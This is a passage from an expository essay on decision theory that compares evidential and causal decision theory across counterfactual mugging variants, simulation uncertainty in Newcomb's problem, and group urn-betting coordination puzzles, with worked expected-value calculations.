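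His more serious objection is that nobody has given a clear test for when two computations count as the same. They may run on different hardware, use different methods, and agree on some inputs but not on others. Suppose a theorist represents the agent and the predictor's model of the agent by a single variable. If the agent takes both boxes, the model does too, so one-boxing does better. If the theorist instead uses two variables with the same value, she can change the agent's choice without changing the model's, which gives the causal theorist's answer of taking both boxes. Drescher thinks the first representation is right, but points out that choosing it assumes the answer the theory was supposed to provide.

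This objection matters most for theories on which the agent chooses the output of a shared procedure. EDT avoids part of the problem because it uses only the probability of the other copy's choice given each act, though estimating that probability still requires judgment about which similarities matter. Schwarz raises a related question about functional decision theory, under which an agent must suppose that a fixed mathematical procedure gives an output it doesn't give. He asks why she shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which is an ordinary supposition that could be true. That seems a natural way to think about same-history copies, since both successors start out as the same kind of agent Ana was.

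### When both outcomes require a choice

Chris Leong and a pseudonymous forum user independently came up with a version of the mugging, called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which Ana has to choose whichever way the coin lands. The predictor tells her the result and asks her for $100. It then gives her $10,000 in her own branch if it predicts that she would have paid after seeing the other result.

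With a perfect predictor, Ana's four possible policies give these results:

| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on either result | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Refuse on either result | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |

Suppose the coin has landed tails. Let r be the probability that the predictor's forecast of what Ana would have done on heads matches what she actually does on tails, whichever act she chooses. EDT's values are:

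- Pay: 10,000r − 100.
- Refuse: 10,000 × (1 − r).

Paying is better when 20,000r > 10,100, or r > 50.5%. When r is 90%, paying is worth $8,900 and refusing $1,000. When r is 50.5%, both are worth $4,950.

Let p be Ana's probability that the predictor has forecast payment on heads. Her act doesn't affect the forecast, so under CDT paying is worth 10,000p − 100 and refusing is worth 10,000p. CDT therefore recommends refusing, which is worth $100 more at any value of r.

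EDT's values here are twice those in the quantum mugging for an agent with all-branch values, so the threshold is the same. But here EDT recommends paying even if Ana cares only about herself.

The other branch doesn't have to exist either. If the coin is deterministic and only one world exists, nobody sees heads, but the predictor has still forecast what Ana would have done on heads. That forecast is a real event in her world and determines how much money she gets. The predictor could also use a digit of pi instead of a coin. It tells her whether the 10,000th digit is odd or even, and forecasts what she would do if it told her the opposite. As long as she can't check the digit, her choice can be evidence of what it forecast, just as it can with a coin.

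The problem is therefore much closer to Newcomb's than the mugging is. One difference is that the forecast concerns a situation Ana isn't in, so even a perfect predictor doesn't guarantee a match. Suppose she is superstitious and pays only on heads. A perfect predictor will forecast this correctly, and r will be zero. If the predictor is right with probability a, Ana would act alike on both results with probability m, and the two are independent, then

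r = a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m).

With both at 90%, r is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. EDT then values paying at $8,100 and refusing at $1,800.

Soares suggests analyzing imperfect matches by separating the cases in which a shared cause fixes both choices from those in which the choices agree only by luck. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and with probability s the same procedure settles what Ana would do on heads and on tails. Otherwise the two choices are independent. The probability of a favorable forecast is then higher by s if she pays than if she refuses, so EDT recommends paying when 10,000 × s is more than 100, which means s only has to be more than 1%.

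If the prize is large enough, even a very weak correlation between copies can make paying the better choice, so EDT can favor paying many years after the copies split. Suppose the predictor tosses a quantum coin but waits some years before asking both successors for money, and assume for illustration that each year brings a 5% chance that they stop sharing the procedure. After ten years s is about 0.6, and paying is still better by roughly $5,900. EDT switches to refusing after about ninety years. If the prize were only $200, s would have to be above 0.5 for EDT to favor paying, and EDT would switch after about fourteen years.

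### Does this support paying in the original mugging?

The usual reason for refusing to pay Nesov's predictor is that the coin landed tails, so what would have happened on heads no longer matters. Leong applies this principle to the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, where someone who follows it refuses on either result and gets nothing, while someone who considers both results gets $9,900 however the coin lands. He concludes that the principle is wrong and that agents should evaluate policies. Once they do, he says, it is natural to pay in the original mugging too. He considers keeping the principle except in problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, but dismisses this exception as unprincipled.

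A critic in the same discussion replies that the two cases offer different reasons to pay. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Ana's payment is linked to $10,000 that she could receive in the actual world. In the original mugging, she knows she won't receive anything, so she can consistently pay gladly in the first case and refuse in the second. EDT with own-branch values gives these answers by applying the same rule to both cases. Leong grants that paying in one case doesn't commit anyone to paying in the other, but he still thinks the new case defeats the strongest objection to paying in the original mugging.

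They also disagree about what Ana should hold fixed when she imagines paying. Leong first argued that she should treat her choices on heads and on tails as independent, because if she used everything she knew about how she decides, she might find that only one act was possible and have nothing to compare. The critic compares Ana to twins in two rooms with different-colored walls, where nobody would expect the color to change their choices. Leong later accepted that Ana might know she will make the same choice on heads and tails without yet knowing which choice. In that case, paying does bring her the prize.

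He then suggested making the problem unequal by asking for $200 on tails instead of $100, but this changes little by itself. On tails, EDT now recommends paying when r is above 0.51 instead of 0.505, and a difference of $100 probably won't make Ana treat the two results differently.

A much larger difference in price makes his point better. Suppose the price is $100 on heads and $9,000 on tails. A policy of paying on either result still gives Ana $9,900 on heads and $1,000 on tails, compared with nothing if she always refuses. But after she sees tails, EDT recommends paying only if r is above 0.95. She might easily think she would have paid the $100 on heads whether or not she now pays the $9,000. Her payment would then be poor evidence of the forecast, and EDT would recommend refusing. Someone who judges policies can recommend paying here without relying on a correlation between the two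 choices.

Even this unequal version is easier than the original mugging, because an Ana who pays on either result does better than an Ana who always refuses, whether the coin lands heads or tails. In the original mugging, the Ana who pays always ends up worse off than if she had refused. One can reasonably accept a policy that helps on every outcome but hesitate over one that helps on heads and hurts on tails. Drescher, who had described a similar case, also favors giving up the money. He says that this is easier to justify if the coin is quantum and many-worlds is true, because the original probabilities then correspond to a real physical distribution. An Ana who has lost an ordinary toss can't appeal to such a distribution, and her similarity to the person who would have seen heads won't gain her anything.

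## What if the agent might be the predictor's simulation?

So far CDT has recommended refusing in every version of the mugging, because Ana's payment comes too late to affect the forecast. This assumes that she is the real Ana. Suppose the predictor forecasts by running a detailed simulation of her, and the simulation is conscious. The simulated Ana will also believe that she has seen a coin land tails and heard the predictor ask for $100. Ana can't tell which of the two she is, and if she is the simulated one, her choice comes before the forecast and causes it.

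### How the uncertainty changes the mugging

Let the predictor toss a fair coin and run one simulation only if it lands heads, showing the simulated Ana a coin that appears to have landed tails. An Ana who seems to see tails is then either the real one, after a toss that landed tails, or the simulated one, after a toss that landed heads. If she is real, paying costs her $100. If she is simulated, paying causes the real Ana to get $10,000. With a probability of 1/2 for each, CDT values paying over refusing by

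0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

This equals the value, before the toss, of the policy of paying. CDT recommends paying as long as Ana assigns a probability above about 1% to being simulated.

This argument works in a single world. Nesov's Ana had reason to refuse because she was certain that the coin had landed tails, but now she can be certain only that it appears to have landed tails. If the coin is quantum and many-worlds is true, the simulated Ana is in the heads branch with Ana-up. So even an agent with own-branch values will care about the $10,000 if she is the simulation, because Ana-up collects it in the same branch.

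The calculation assumes that a simulation cares about the real person's money. The simulated Ana can't spend anything, and the predictor will presumably switch her off once she has chosen. If Ana cared only about what happened to her, then as a simulation she wouldn't care how her choice affected the forecast, so her choice would matter to her only if she were real. She would therefore have to choose as though she were real, and CDT would again recommend refusing.

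Unlike uncertainty about whether she is a simulation, uncertainty about which same-history copy she is gives a CDT agent no reason to pay. If Ana hasn't yet looked at a quantum coin, she may not know whether she is Ana-up or Ana-down, but neither successor's payment has any effect in the other's branch.

The simulation must also influence the predictor's forecast. Suppose the predictor bases its forecast on a questionnaire, while a friend of Ana's, who has no influence on the predictor, simulates her whenever the coin lands heads. Paying costs $100 if she is real and achieves nothing if she is the friend's simulation. If she gives these two possibilities equal credence, paying has an expected value of −$50, so CDT recommends refusing.

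### Predictors who don't simulate anyone

Whether Ana should suspect that she is a simulation depends on how the predictor works. The statistician Radford Neal thinks the right answer to Newcomb's problem depends on this too. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) starts with predictors that people could build with present technology.

Such a predictor sorts people into categories by facts such as education or height, and finds out how often people in each category take one box. In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. A predictor that always forecast the majority choice in a person's category would be correct for 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. It can be equally reliable for both groups by forecasting one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of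 the larger one, which makes it correct for 77% of each group. At that accuracy, EDT values taking one box at $770,000 and taking both at $231,000, while CDT still recommends taking both.

The data would be hard to collect, because people may choose differently when the question is only hypothetical. The predictor would have to persuade test subjects that it already had a good record, watch what they chose, and adjust the accuracy it claimed until it matched its actual accuracy. Neal thinks this would be expensive and unethical but perfectly possible.

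The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried something similar in 1992. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had studied their earlier choices in the session and forecast the next one. No such program existed, but 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later calculated that a simple rule applied to the earlier choices would have been right about 70% of the time for each group. Neal points out that this figure is probably too high, because they picked the rule to fit the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

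EDT recommends one box only if the participant doesn't know too much about the predictor's method. If she knew that she was in the larger category and that the predictor predicts one box for 13.9% of the people in it, the expected value of taking one box would be $139,000 and of taking both $140,000, so EDT would also recommend both. Neal uses a series of Bayesian models to check when she can still rely on the predictor's overall accuracy. She can if she doesn't know her category, and often even if she does, provided she has little idea how people in it choose.

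Neal defends taking both boxes by working up from easier cases, starting with a standard example called the smoking lesion. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. Evidential theorists can agree too, because once she notices her desire, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Neal then changes the case so that everybody has the same desire, and the lesion instead influences how people reason about such decisions. Now she gets evidence that she has the lesion only by deciding to smoke, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. He thinks she should still smoke.

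His next case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most people would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. A participant knows that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, thinks the two equally likely, and considers herself typical. She should be 80% confident that the opaque box is full if she takes one box, and 20% confident if she takes both. EDT therefore values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000. But within any population, either everyone gets the million or nobody does, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one, and one-boxers can't point to their wealth as evidence that they chose well.

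This is a good argument about the impersonal case. It's less decisive when the predictor makes a separate forecast for each person, because one-boxers then do leave richer on average. Neal replies by imagining a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their churches, their reading and perhaps their bowling scores. The predictor bases its forecasts on some of these differences, and the participant doesn't know which. Neal argues that if she knew every cause linking her choice to the forecast, she would clearly do best to take both boxes, whatever those causes were, so she should take both even without knowing them.

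The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this last step. He argues that the agent faces a different problem once she learns about the causes, because her choice is no longer evidence of what is in the box, and that ignoring this difference assumes EDT is wrong. Neal answers that in his version of the smoking lesion, EDT would recommend paying for a test even though the person would smoke whatever the result, which seems to him clearly irrational. A committed evidential theorist could accept this recommendation, since the test would let the person smoke without the decision being bad news.

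If the predictor in the mugging worked from categories, Ana would have no reason to think she was simulated, and CDT would recommend refusing.

### Why near-perfect prediction might need a simulation

Neal doubts that categories could ever give an accuracy of, say, 99.99%. A person's choice may depend on which memory comes to mind, or on whether her pencil breaks while she works out the answer. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to measure her brain in great detail and simulate her thoughts and the room she is sitting in. Quantum theory rules out an exact copy of her physical state, and nobody knows whether a rougher copy would be good enough. Neal calls the idea fantastic but grants it for the sake of argument.

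He also assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works the way a mind does is conscious. Someone who thinks a simulation would have no experiences can be sure she isn't one. He thinks she should then treat the predictor like one that uses categories, and take both boxes.

If she can't rule out being the simulation, CDT's calculation changes. A real participant loses $1,000 by taking one box. A simulated participant who takes one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real one's box. With even credence, taking one box is better by

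0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

This sum doesn't include the predictor's accuracy. EDT also recommends taking one box, by a margin of $999,000 times the accuracy. For a nearly perfect predictor, that is about twice CDT's margin, because EDT also counts the choice as evidence that the other participant will take one box. Neal concludes that people are right to want to take one box when the predictor is almost never wrong, but that this doesn't favor EDT over CDT.

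He finds it bizarre for a simulation not to care about the real participant, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and the simulation can never be sure that she isn't the real one. He even doubts that such indifference is coherent, because everybody changes from minute to minute, and a person who cared only about exactly who she is now would have no reason to care about her own future.

A selfish person can reply that she may care about her future because it continues her present life, whereas the real participant's life doesn't continue the simulation's. Ana-down could stop caring about Ana-up after the split on the same grounds. It seems natural for a simulated Ana to wish the real one well, but CDT doesn't require it, so the recommendation to take one box depends partly on her values.

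A simulation would also remove the difficulty in the two-stage game that Schwarz describes and Neal discusses in Ahmed's version. A CDT agent who had to choose her boxes and her bet together couldn't settle on taking one box and betting on the predictor, for $125, because she would then prefer to take both boxes and bet against it, for $175.

But suppose she may be the simulation, and expects her other self to follow the $125 plan. If she is simulated and takes both boxes, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the real participant loses $75 on the bet. The apparent improvement is therefore worth (175 − 75) ÷ 2 = $50 on average, so she can settle on the plan that pays $125. Neal argues that nobody could run this game properly without simulation, because people following CDT would keep changing their minds until their final choices were effectively random, and the predictor couldn't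 reach the accuracy the game requires.

### More than one simulation

A predictor with somewhat unreliable simulations might run three of them and go by the majority. Suppose the real participant and all three simulations take one box with the same probability p, each deciding independently. At least two simulations take one box with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the real participant expects

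1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p) dollars.

Neal finds that this is highest when p is about 0.99983. With a small chance of taking both boxes, the real participant sometimes gets an extra $1,000, and she loses the million only if at least two of the three simulations take both boxes. The gain over always taking one box is eight cents. It would be about $8.43 if the opaque box could hold only $10,000. Neal admits the gain is underwhelming, but it shows that a real person and her simulations needn't always choose alike to do as well as possible.

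A participant using CDT can reach the same p from the inside. She gives a probability of 1/4 to being real and 3/4 to being one of the simulations. A simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Taking one box instead of two therefore gains her

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 1/4 × 1,000,

which is zero at the best value of p. If she leaned slightly further towards one box, the expression would turn negative and push her back.

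She could also settle on always taking both boxes. If she is sure that every other version of her will take both, her choice alone can't change the majority. The first term is then zero, and taking one box is worse by $250. She would end up with $1,000, although a policy of nearly always taking one box would have brought her about $1 million.

Simulations can also mislead someone who counts them carelessly. Suppose the predictor in the mugging charges $101 on tails, gives a reward of only $100 on heads, and runs two simulations on heads instead of one. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 101 = −$0.50, so someone who played often would steadily lose money. But Ana might reason that two of the three Anas who seem to see tails are simulated, and give herself a probability of 2/3 of being one of them. She would then value paying at

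2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 101 = $33.

This sum counts the $100 twice. It has to include both simulated Anas, but their two payments bring the real Ana only one reward. The effect of one payment depends on how the predictor uses the two results. If it picks one simulation at random and ignores the other, a simulated payment has a 50% chance of counting, so it causes an expected gain of $50. Paying is then worth 2/3 × 50 − 1/3 × 101, or about −$0.33, and CDT correctly recommends refusing.

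The correction doesn't always work. Suppose the predictor gives the reward only if both simulations pay. If Ana is confident that the other simulation will pay, her own simulated payment decides whether the real Ana gets the whole $100, and paying is still worth $33. If she is confident that the other will refuse, a simulated payment achieves nothing, and paying is worth about −$33.67. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so a CDT agent who expects her other selves to pay will keep following a policy that loses money.

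### When can CDT recover the best policy?

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study this approach in general in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* They ask whether some set of self-locating beliefs would lead a CDT agent to the best policy, meaning the one she would have chosen beforehand if she had taken into account everything that depends on her policy, causally or not.

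One of their examples is a Newcomb predictor that is right 75% of the time. They model it as tossing a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and on tails, it simulates the agent and bases that decision on the simulation's choice. The agent therefore decides once if the coin lands heads, but twice if it lands tails, counting the simulation.

This has the structure of a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say 1/2, because she was certain to wake either way. "Thirders" say 1/3, because on average one waking in three follows heads.

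In the Newcomb case, a halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3. Under CDT, taking one box is better by $249,250 with the halfer's beliefs and by about $332,667 with the thirder's. The best policy is also to take one box, which is worth $750,000, compared with $251,000 for taking both.

The two views can lead to different choices, however. Return to the mugging in which the predictor picks one of two simulations at random, and raise the reward from $100 to $150. The policy of paying is now worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 101 = $24.50. A simulated payment causes an expected gain of $75, so CDT gives these values for paying:

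- With a halfer's beliefs: 1/2 × 75 − 1/2 × 101 = −$13.
- With a thirder's beliefs: 2/3 × 75 − 1/3 × 101 = about $16.33.

Only the thirder pays. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when all the dependence in a problem comes from exact copies, a CDT agent with a generalized version of the thirder's beliefs can always settle on the best policy. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this result extends to agents that are similar but not exact copies.

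They describe the resemblance by a function that gives the other party's probability of an act for each probability the agent might choose. In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora takes a drug that makes her decide twice without remembering the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

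F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Nobody is actually running simulations, but the formula is the same as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as though Theodora ran six simulations in all, and a thirder would assign probability 6/7 to being one of them.

Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate and 5 if only Theodora does. If Theodora defects, Dorothea gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Her expected payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which peaks at about 2.19 when she cooperates about 88% of the time. Always cooperating and always defecting each give about 2.08. With the beliefs just described, she can settle on the 88% policy under CDT. She can also settle on always defecting, because one simulated vote for cooperating can't change a majority that she is sure will defect.

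Simulations can model the problem exactly only if the dependence function is a certain kind of polynomial. Cooper and colleagues prove two results that apply more generally. If the function is continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate the problem ever more closely, and some of the policies CDT supports in those models approach the best ones. If the function is differentiable, the agent can base her self-locating beliefs on how steeply the other party's behavior changes near her own policy. CDT then supports every best policy, and no simulation model is needed.

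The approach can fail if the function jumps, as it would if a predictor rewarded only people who were certain to pay. For some problems with jumps, they show that no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs always lets a CDT agent settle on the best policy. They also have to assume that decisions at different times are independent once everyone's policies are fixed.

These results are about which policies CDT can support, so they don't guarantee that an agent will end up with a good one. They also leave open whether she ought to hold the necessary beliefs when nobody is running a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might, because perhaps identifying with something should depend only on how it behaves. She should then treat anything certain to act exactly as she does as a copy of herself. This view is hard to accept in Neal's town, where the predictor may work from a table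 of bowling scores. CDT would recommend one box there only if a participant gave some probability to being part of the predictor's calculation.

### Can a causal theorist rely on this?

This kind of uncertainty can't rescue CDT in every case. In Joe Carlsmith's example of deterministic twins, each twin can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. A twin may not know which of the two it is, but in either room, taking the money makes it $1,000 richer, while sending the money only benefits somebody it doesn't care about. The uncertainty helped in the mugging because both the real and the simulated Ana wanted the real Ana to have the money. Each twin wants money for itself, so CDT still recommends taking the $1,000, and each twin ends up with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

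One reply is to accept this result, as Neal does for a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs between two embezzlers who care only about money. If embezzlers are paired at random, those who cooperate end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who don't. He suspects that people who dislike this conclusion are relying on moral feelings that the case rules out. But the point about random pairs doesn't apply to perfect copies, since a twin who sends the money is certain to receive a million. Neal also limits his claims about Newcomb's problem to human participants. He thinks the right choice may be different for an artificial intelligence that a predictor could copy exactly, and Carlsmith's twins are programs of this kind.

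A causal theorist could instead use the method of Cooper and colleagues. Each twin would assign a probability of 1/2 to being a simulation of itself that determines what the other twin does, while still wanting the money to go to the original. Sending would then be better by $499,500, as in Newcomb's problem. But the agent deciding in the other room is the other twin, which wants the money for itself.

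Even when there is a simulation, marking it might remove Ana's uncertainty about whether she is real. Suppose that the simulated Ana always wears a red hat and the real Ana a blue one, like Carlsmith's twins with their different-colored hats, and that both Anas know this. If Ana is wearing a blue hat, she is certain that she is real, and CDT recommends refusing.

The causal theorist has a good reply. If the simulated Ana wore a red hat, she would be certain that she was simulated, and CDT would recommend paying for the real Ana's benefit. The predictor would then wrongly forecast that the real Ana pays. To forecast correctly, it has to put a blue hat on the simulation too, and then Ana can no longer infer from her blue hat that she is real. In general, an accurate simulation has to include any sign that would change her choice.

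This reply works only if the predictor needs a conscious simulation. Neal's argument that it does is strongest for people who haven't made up their minds, whose choices might depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. But many people have settled views about Newcomb's problem. Nate Soares pointed out that a predictor could foresee his choice from the short piece of reasoning behind it. Such a predictor might almost never be wrong about people like him, or about committed causal theorists, and wouldn't need to create anyone who could wonder whether she was real. A causal theorist who knew the predictor worked this way would take both boxes and almost always leave with $1,000.

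## What happens when many agents hold the same evidence?

Twenty ordinary people who each draw a ball from an urn can fail to keep to a plan, even with no predictor involved. In the original case, which Yudkowsky described in the forum post *Outlawing Anthropics*, twenty copies of one person wake up in green or red rooms. A commenter, Psy-Kosh, then showed that the problem doesn't require copies. The urn version below comes from *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* (Neal 2023). EDT has trouble keeping to the best plan in the urn bet, as CDT did in the mugging.

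### The urn bet

An experimenter picks one of two urns with equal probability. One holds 18 green balls and 2 red, and the other holds 2 green and 18 red. Ana and nineteen other people each take a ball and look at it in private. Everyone with a green ball then decides whether to accept a bet. If all the green holders accept, the group wins $1 for every green ball and loses $3 for every red one, and the twenty people share the total equally. If even one green holder refuses, nobody wins or loses anything. The group can discuss strategy before the draw but can't communicate after it.

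With the mostly green urn, the bet brings the group 18 − 6 = $12. With the mostly red urn, it brings 2 − 54 = −$52. Before the draw, the two plans are worth:

- Accept if green: 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−52) = −20.
- Refuse if green: 0.

So they agree to refuse, and then Ana draws a green ball. She had an 18/20 chance of doing so with the mostly green urn and a 2/20 chance with the other. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the mostly green urn is now

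(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Suppose that Ana follows EDT, has own-branch values, and treats all the green holders as choosing alike. Her acceptance is then evidence that the bet will go ahead, and she values the two acts as follows:

- Accept: 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−52) = +5.60.
- Refuse: 0.

Ana therefore accepts. If the other green holders reason as she does, the group loses $20 on average each time it plays. Before the draw, she would have wanted the group to pay up to $20 to stop its members from accepting, so her theory is reflectively inconsistent here. Her own share is a twentieth of the total in every case, so selfishness isn't the cause. For her personally, accepting is worth −$1 before the draw and +$0.28 after it.

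A person who draws a red ball assigns the mostly green urn a probability of only 0.1, so if the bet goes ahead she expects the group to get 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 52 = −$45.60. Each person has an even chance of drawing either color, so the expected value before the draw is the average of $5.60 and −$45.60, which is −$20. But only the green holders vote, and their draws have raised their estimate of what the bet is worth.

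### The same problem with a charity

Psy-Kosh's other version removes personal gain. The forum thread *has anyone solved psykoshs nonanthropic problem* restates it with ten people who all want to help children in Africa. An organizer tosses a coin and makes one of them a "decider" if it lands heads, or nine if it lands tails. The deciders, who don't know how many deciders there are, each say "yea" or "nay". If they all say yea, the organizer gives a charity $1,000 on tails but only $100 on heads. If they all say nay, the charity gets $700 either way, and if they disagree it gets nothing.

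| | All deciders say yea | All deciders say nay |
|---|---|---|
| Expected donation before the toss | $550 | $700 |
| Expected donation for someone who learns she is a decider | $910 | $700 |

The post's challenge is to say which answer is right and find the error in the other, without simply appealing to reflective consistency.

Several replies attribute the error to double counting. One participant proposes that a decider should take only a share of the credit, since her decision is one of nine if the coin landed tails and the only one if it landed heads. Yea is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110, and nay is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. These are a fifth of $550 and $700 because there are five deciders on average. The same correction works for the urns, where accepting is worth 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2, a tenth of the −$20 the group expected beforehand.

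Dividing the payoff this way gives the right ranking, but it's hard to justify as an account of each decider's responsibility. On tails, any one of the nine can forfeit the whole $1,000 by saying nay, so it seems odd to credit each of them with only $111. The division does correctly compensate for the number of people doing the same calculation. When the urn is mostly green, eighteen people each count the group's $12 gain, whereas only two count the $52 loss when it's mostly red. If each green holder had a separate bet with these stakes, there would be eighteen wins against two losses and accepting would be the better plan, but the group has only one bet.

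Another participant replaces the deciders with people holding rocks and gives the choice to an outsider. If she opens a door at random and finds someone with a rock, she should say yea, because a rock is nine times as likely on tails. She is right to use the 90% here, and she would have agreed before opening the door. If instead a host who knows where the rocks are always shows her someone with one, she would see a rock however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin and should say nay. A plan for "whoever turns out to be a decider" is like the second case, although each decider is in the position of the first.

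### One vote among twenty

Neal accepts the 90% and still thinks a green holder has no reason to break the agreement. The group can expect $5.60 if *all* the green holders accept, and Ana chooses only for herself. She can stop the bet by refusing, but it goes ahead only if the other green holders accept too.

Suppose that each of the other green holders accepts with probability p, independently of the rest and of what Ana does. With the mostly green urn, seventeen others have to accept, which has probability p¹⁷. With the mostly red urn, only one other has to. Ana's acceptance is therefore worth

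0.9 × 12 × p¹⁷ + 0.1 × (−52) × p = 10.8p¹⁷ − 5.2p.

| Chance that each other green holder accepts | Value to the group of Ana's acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 1% | −$0.05 |
| 50% | −$2.60 |
| 80% | −$3.92 |
| 90% | −$2.88 |
| 95.5% | about $0 |
| 99% | +$3.96 |
| 100% | +$5.60 |

The value is negative until p reaches about 0.955. When p is 0.9, seventeen people will all accept only about one time in six, compared with nine times in ten for a single person. So even though the urn is probably the mostly green one, Ana's acceptance has only a 15% chance of winning the group $12 and a 9% chance of losing it $52, for an average loss of $2.88.

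CDT recommends this calculation because Ana's choice has no effect on anyone else's. If she is sure that the others will keep to the agreement, accepting and refusing are both worth nothing, so CDT permits either. But as Neal points out, there is always some chance that somebody will break the agreement, and with p slightly above zero, CDT recommends refusing.

CDT also allows a much worse result. If Ana has good reason to think that all the others will accept, then she should accept too. One commenter found this hard to believe, because a charity playing the game this way would see its money steadily disappear. Neal answered with a calculation made before the draw. If everyone else always accepts when they have a green ball, a policy of accepting gives −$20. If Ana alone has a policy of refusing, she stops the bet only when her own ball is green. The group is left with

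(1/20) × 12 + (9/20) × (−52) = −$22.80,

because in the remaining cases she has a red ball and no vote. She mostly stops bets that the group would have won. The commenter agreed.

The same sum explains why a CDT agent doesn't change her mind when she sees her ball. She has an even chance of drawing green, so for any fixed p, a policy of accepting is worth exactly half as much to her before the draw as the act of accepting is afterward, and the two values have the same sign. But if twenty CDT agents expect one another to accept, they will all be right, they will lose $20 a game, and none of them can do better alone. Their agreement to refuse protects them because it gives each a reason to expect a low p.

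EDT agents can't rely so easily on the agreement. Suppose there is a probability s that one shared way of reasoning settles every green holder's choice, and that otherwise the others accept independently with probability p. Under EDT, Ana's acceptance is worth

5.6s + (1 − s) × (10.8p¹⁷ − 5.2p).

If p is 10%, this is positive once s is above about 8.5%. If p is zero, any positive s is enough. Ana's reason for accepting also matters. If her hand slipped, her acceptance would be no evidence about anybody else. If she accepted because of the $5.60 figure, others with green balls might well have done the same, which makes the argument more attractive to an EDT agent.

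The charity version gives a CDT agent a firmer reason to keep to the plan, because the charity gets nothing if the deciders disagree. If the others all say nay, Ana's nay is worth $700 and her yea only $10. If they all say yea, her yea is worth $910 and her nay $70. If she is unsure what they will say, she should say yea only if each of them will do so with a probability above about 71%.

Yudkowsky suggested a penalty of this sort for his own problem, with everyone losing $50 if the answers conflicted, to help causal agents coordinate. *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* also mentions versions that punish disagreement severely. In the urn bet, as Neal says, the penalty would make a group that had agreed to refuse even more likely to do so. But it would also make the bad outcome easier to reach. If the group loses $1,000 whenever its green holders disagree,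 Ana mainly needs to match the majority, and she should accept once p is above about 51%, instead of 95.5%.

### When it pays to be unpredictable

Neal then reverses the payoffs. If the bet goes ahead, the group wins $3 for every red ball and loses $1 for every green one, for a total of −$12 with the mostly green urn and +$52 with the mostly red one. A plan in which every green holder accepts now has an expected value of +$20.

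The group can do better. If each green holder accepts with probability p, using her own random device, the plan is worth

0.5 × (−12) × p¹⁸ + 0.5 × 52 × p² = 26p² − 6p¹⁸.

The expected payoff is highest, at $21.09, when each green holder accepts with a probability p of about 0.955. Two green holders then both accept 91% of the time, but eighteen all accept only 44% of the time. The bet is therefore more likely to go ahead when it's profitable than when it isn't, even though nobody knows which urn the group has. People who always acted as exact copies of one another, including in how their random devices came out, could expect at most $20.

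A CDT agent can follow this plan. If the others accept with probability 0.955, accepting has an expected value of exactly zero for her, so she gains nothing by departing from the plan. If she thought they accepted slightly less often, she would do better to accept, and if slightly more often, to refuse. Neal admits that the result is "somewhat disappointing", because at the best value of p his theory permits her to randomize but does not recommend it. A later commenter objects that this shows little, because the argument assumes the others will keep to the plan when they have no positive reason to either.

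EDT fares worse with these payoffs as well. If Ana must either always accept or always refuse, and assumes the other green holders choose as she does, accepting is worth 0.9 × (−12) + 0.1 × 52 = −$5.60. She refuses, and the group misses out on a plan worth $20. If she can randomize, and assumes that everyone accepts with the same probability p, she maximizes 5.2p² − 10.8p¹⁸, which gives a p of about 0.83. The group then makes about $17.81 a game, $3.28 less than with the best plan, because she gives too much weight to the urn that produces more people like her.

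Randomizing can even make the bet worth taking at the original payoffs if the rule changes so that one green holder's acceptance is enough for it to go ahead. A critic raised this case, thinking it would defeat Neal's approach. Another participant replied that people should then accept a small percentage of the time, and the critic conceded the point. If each green holder accepts with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one accepts is about 17% with eighteen of them and 2% with two. The best probability is about 4.5%, which makes the plan worth $1.09, compared with nothing for always refusing.

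### Did Neal change the problem?

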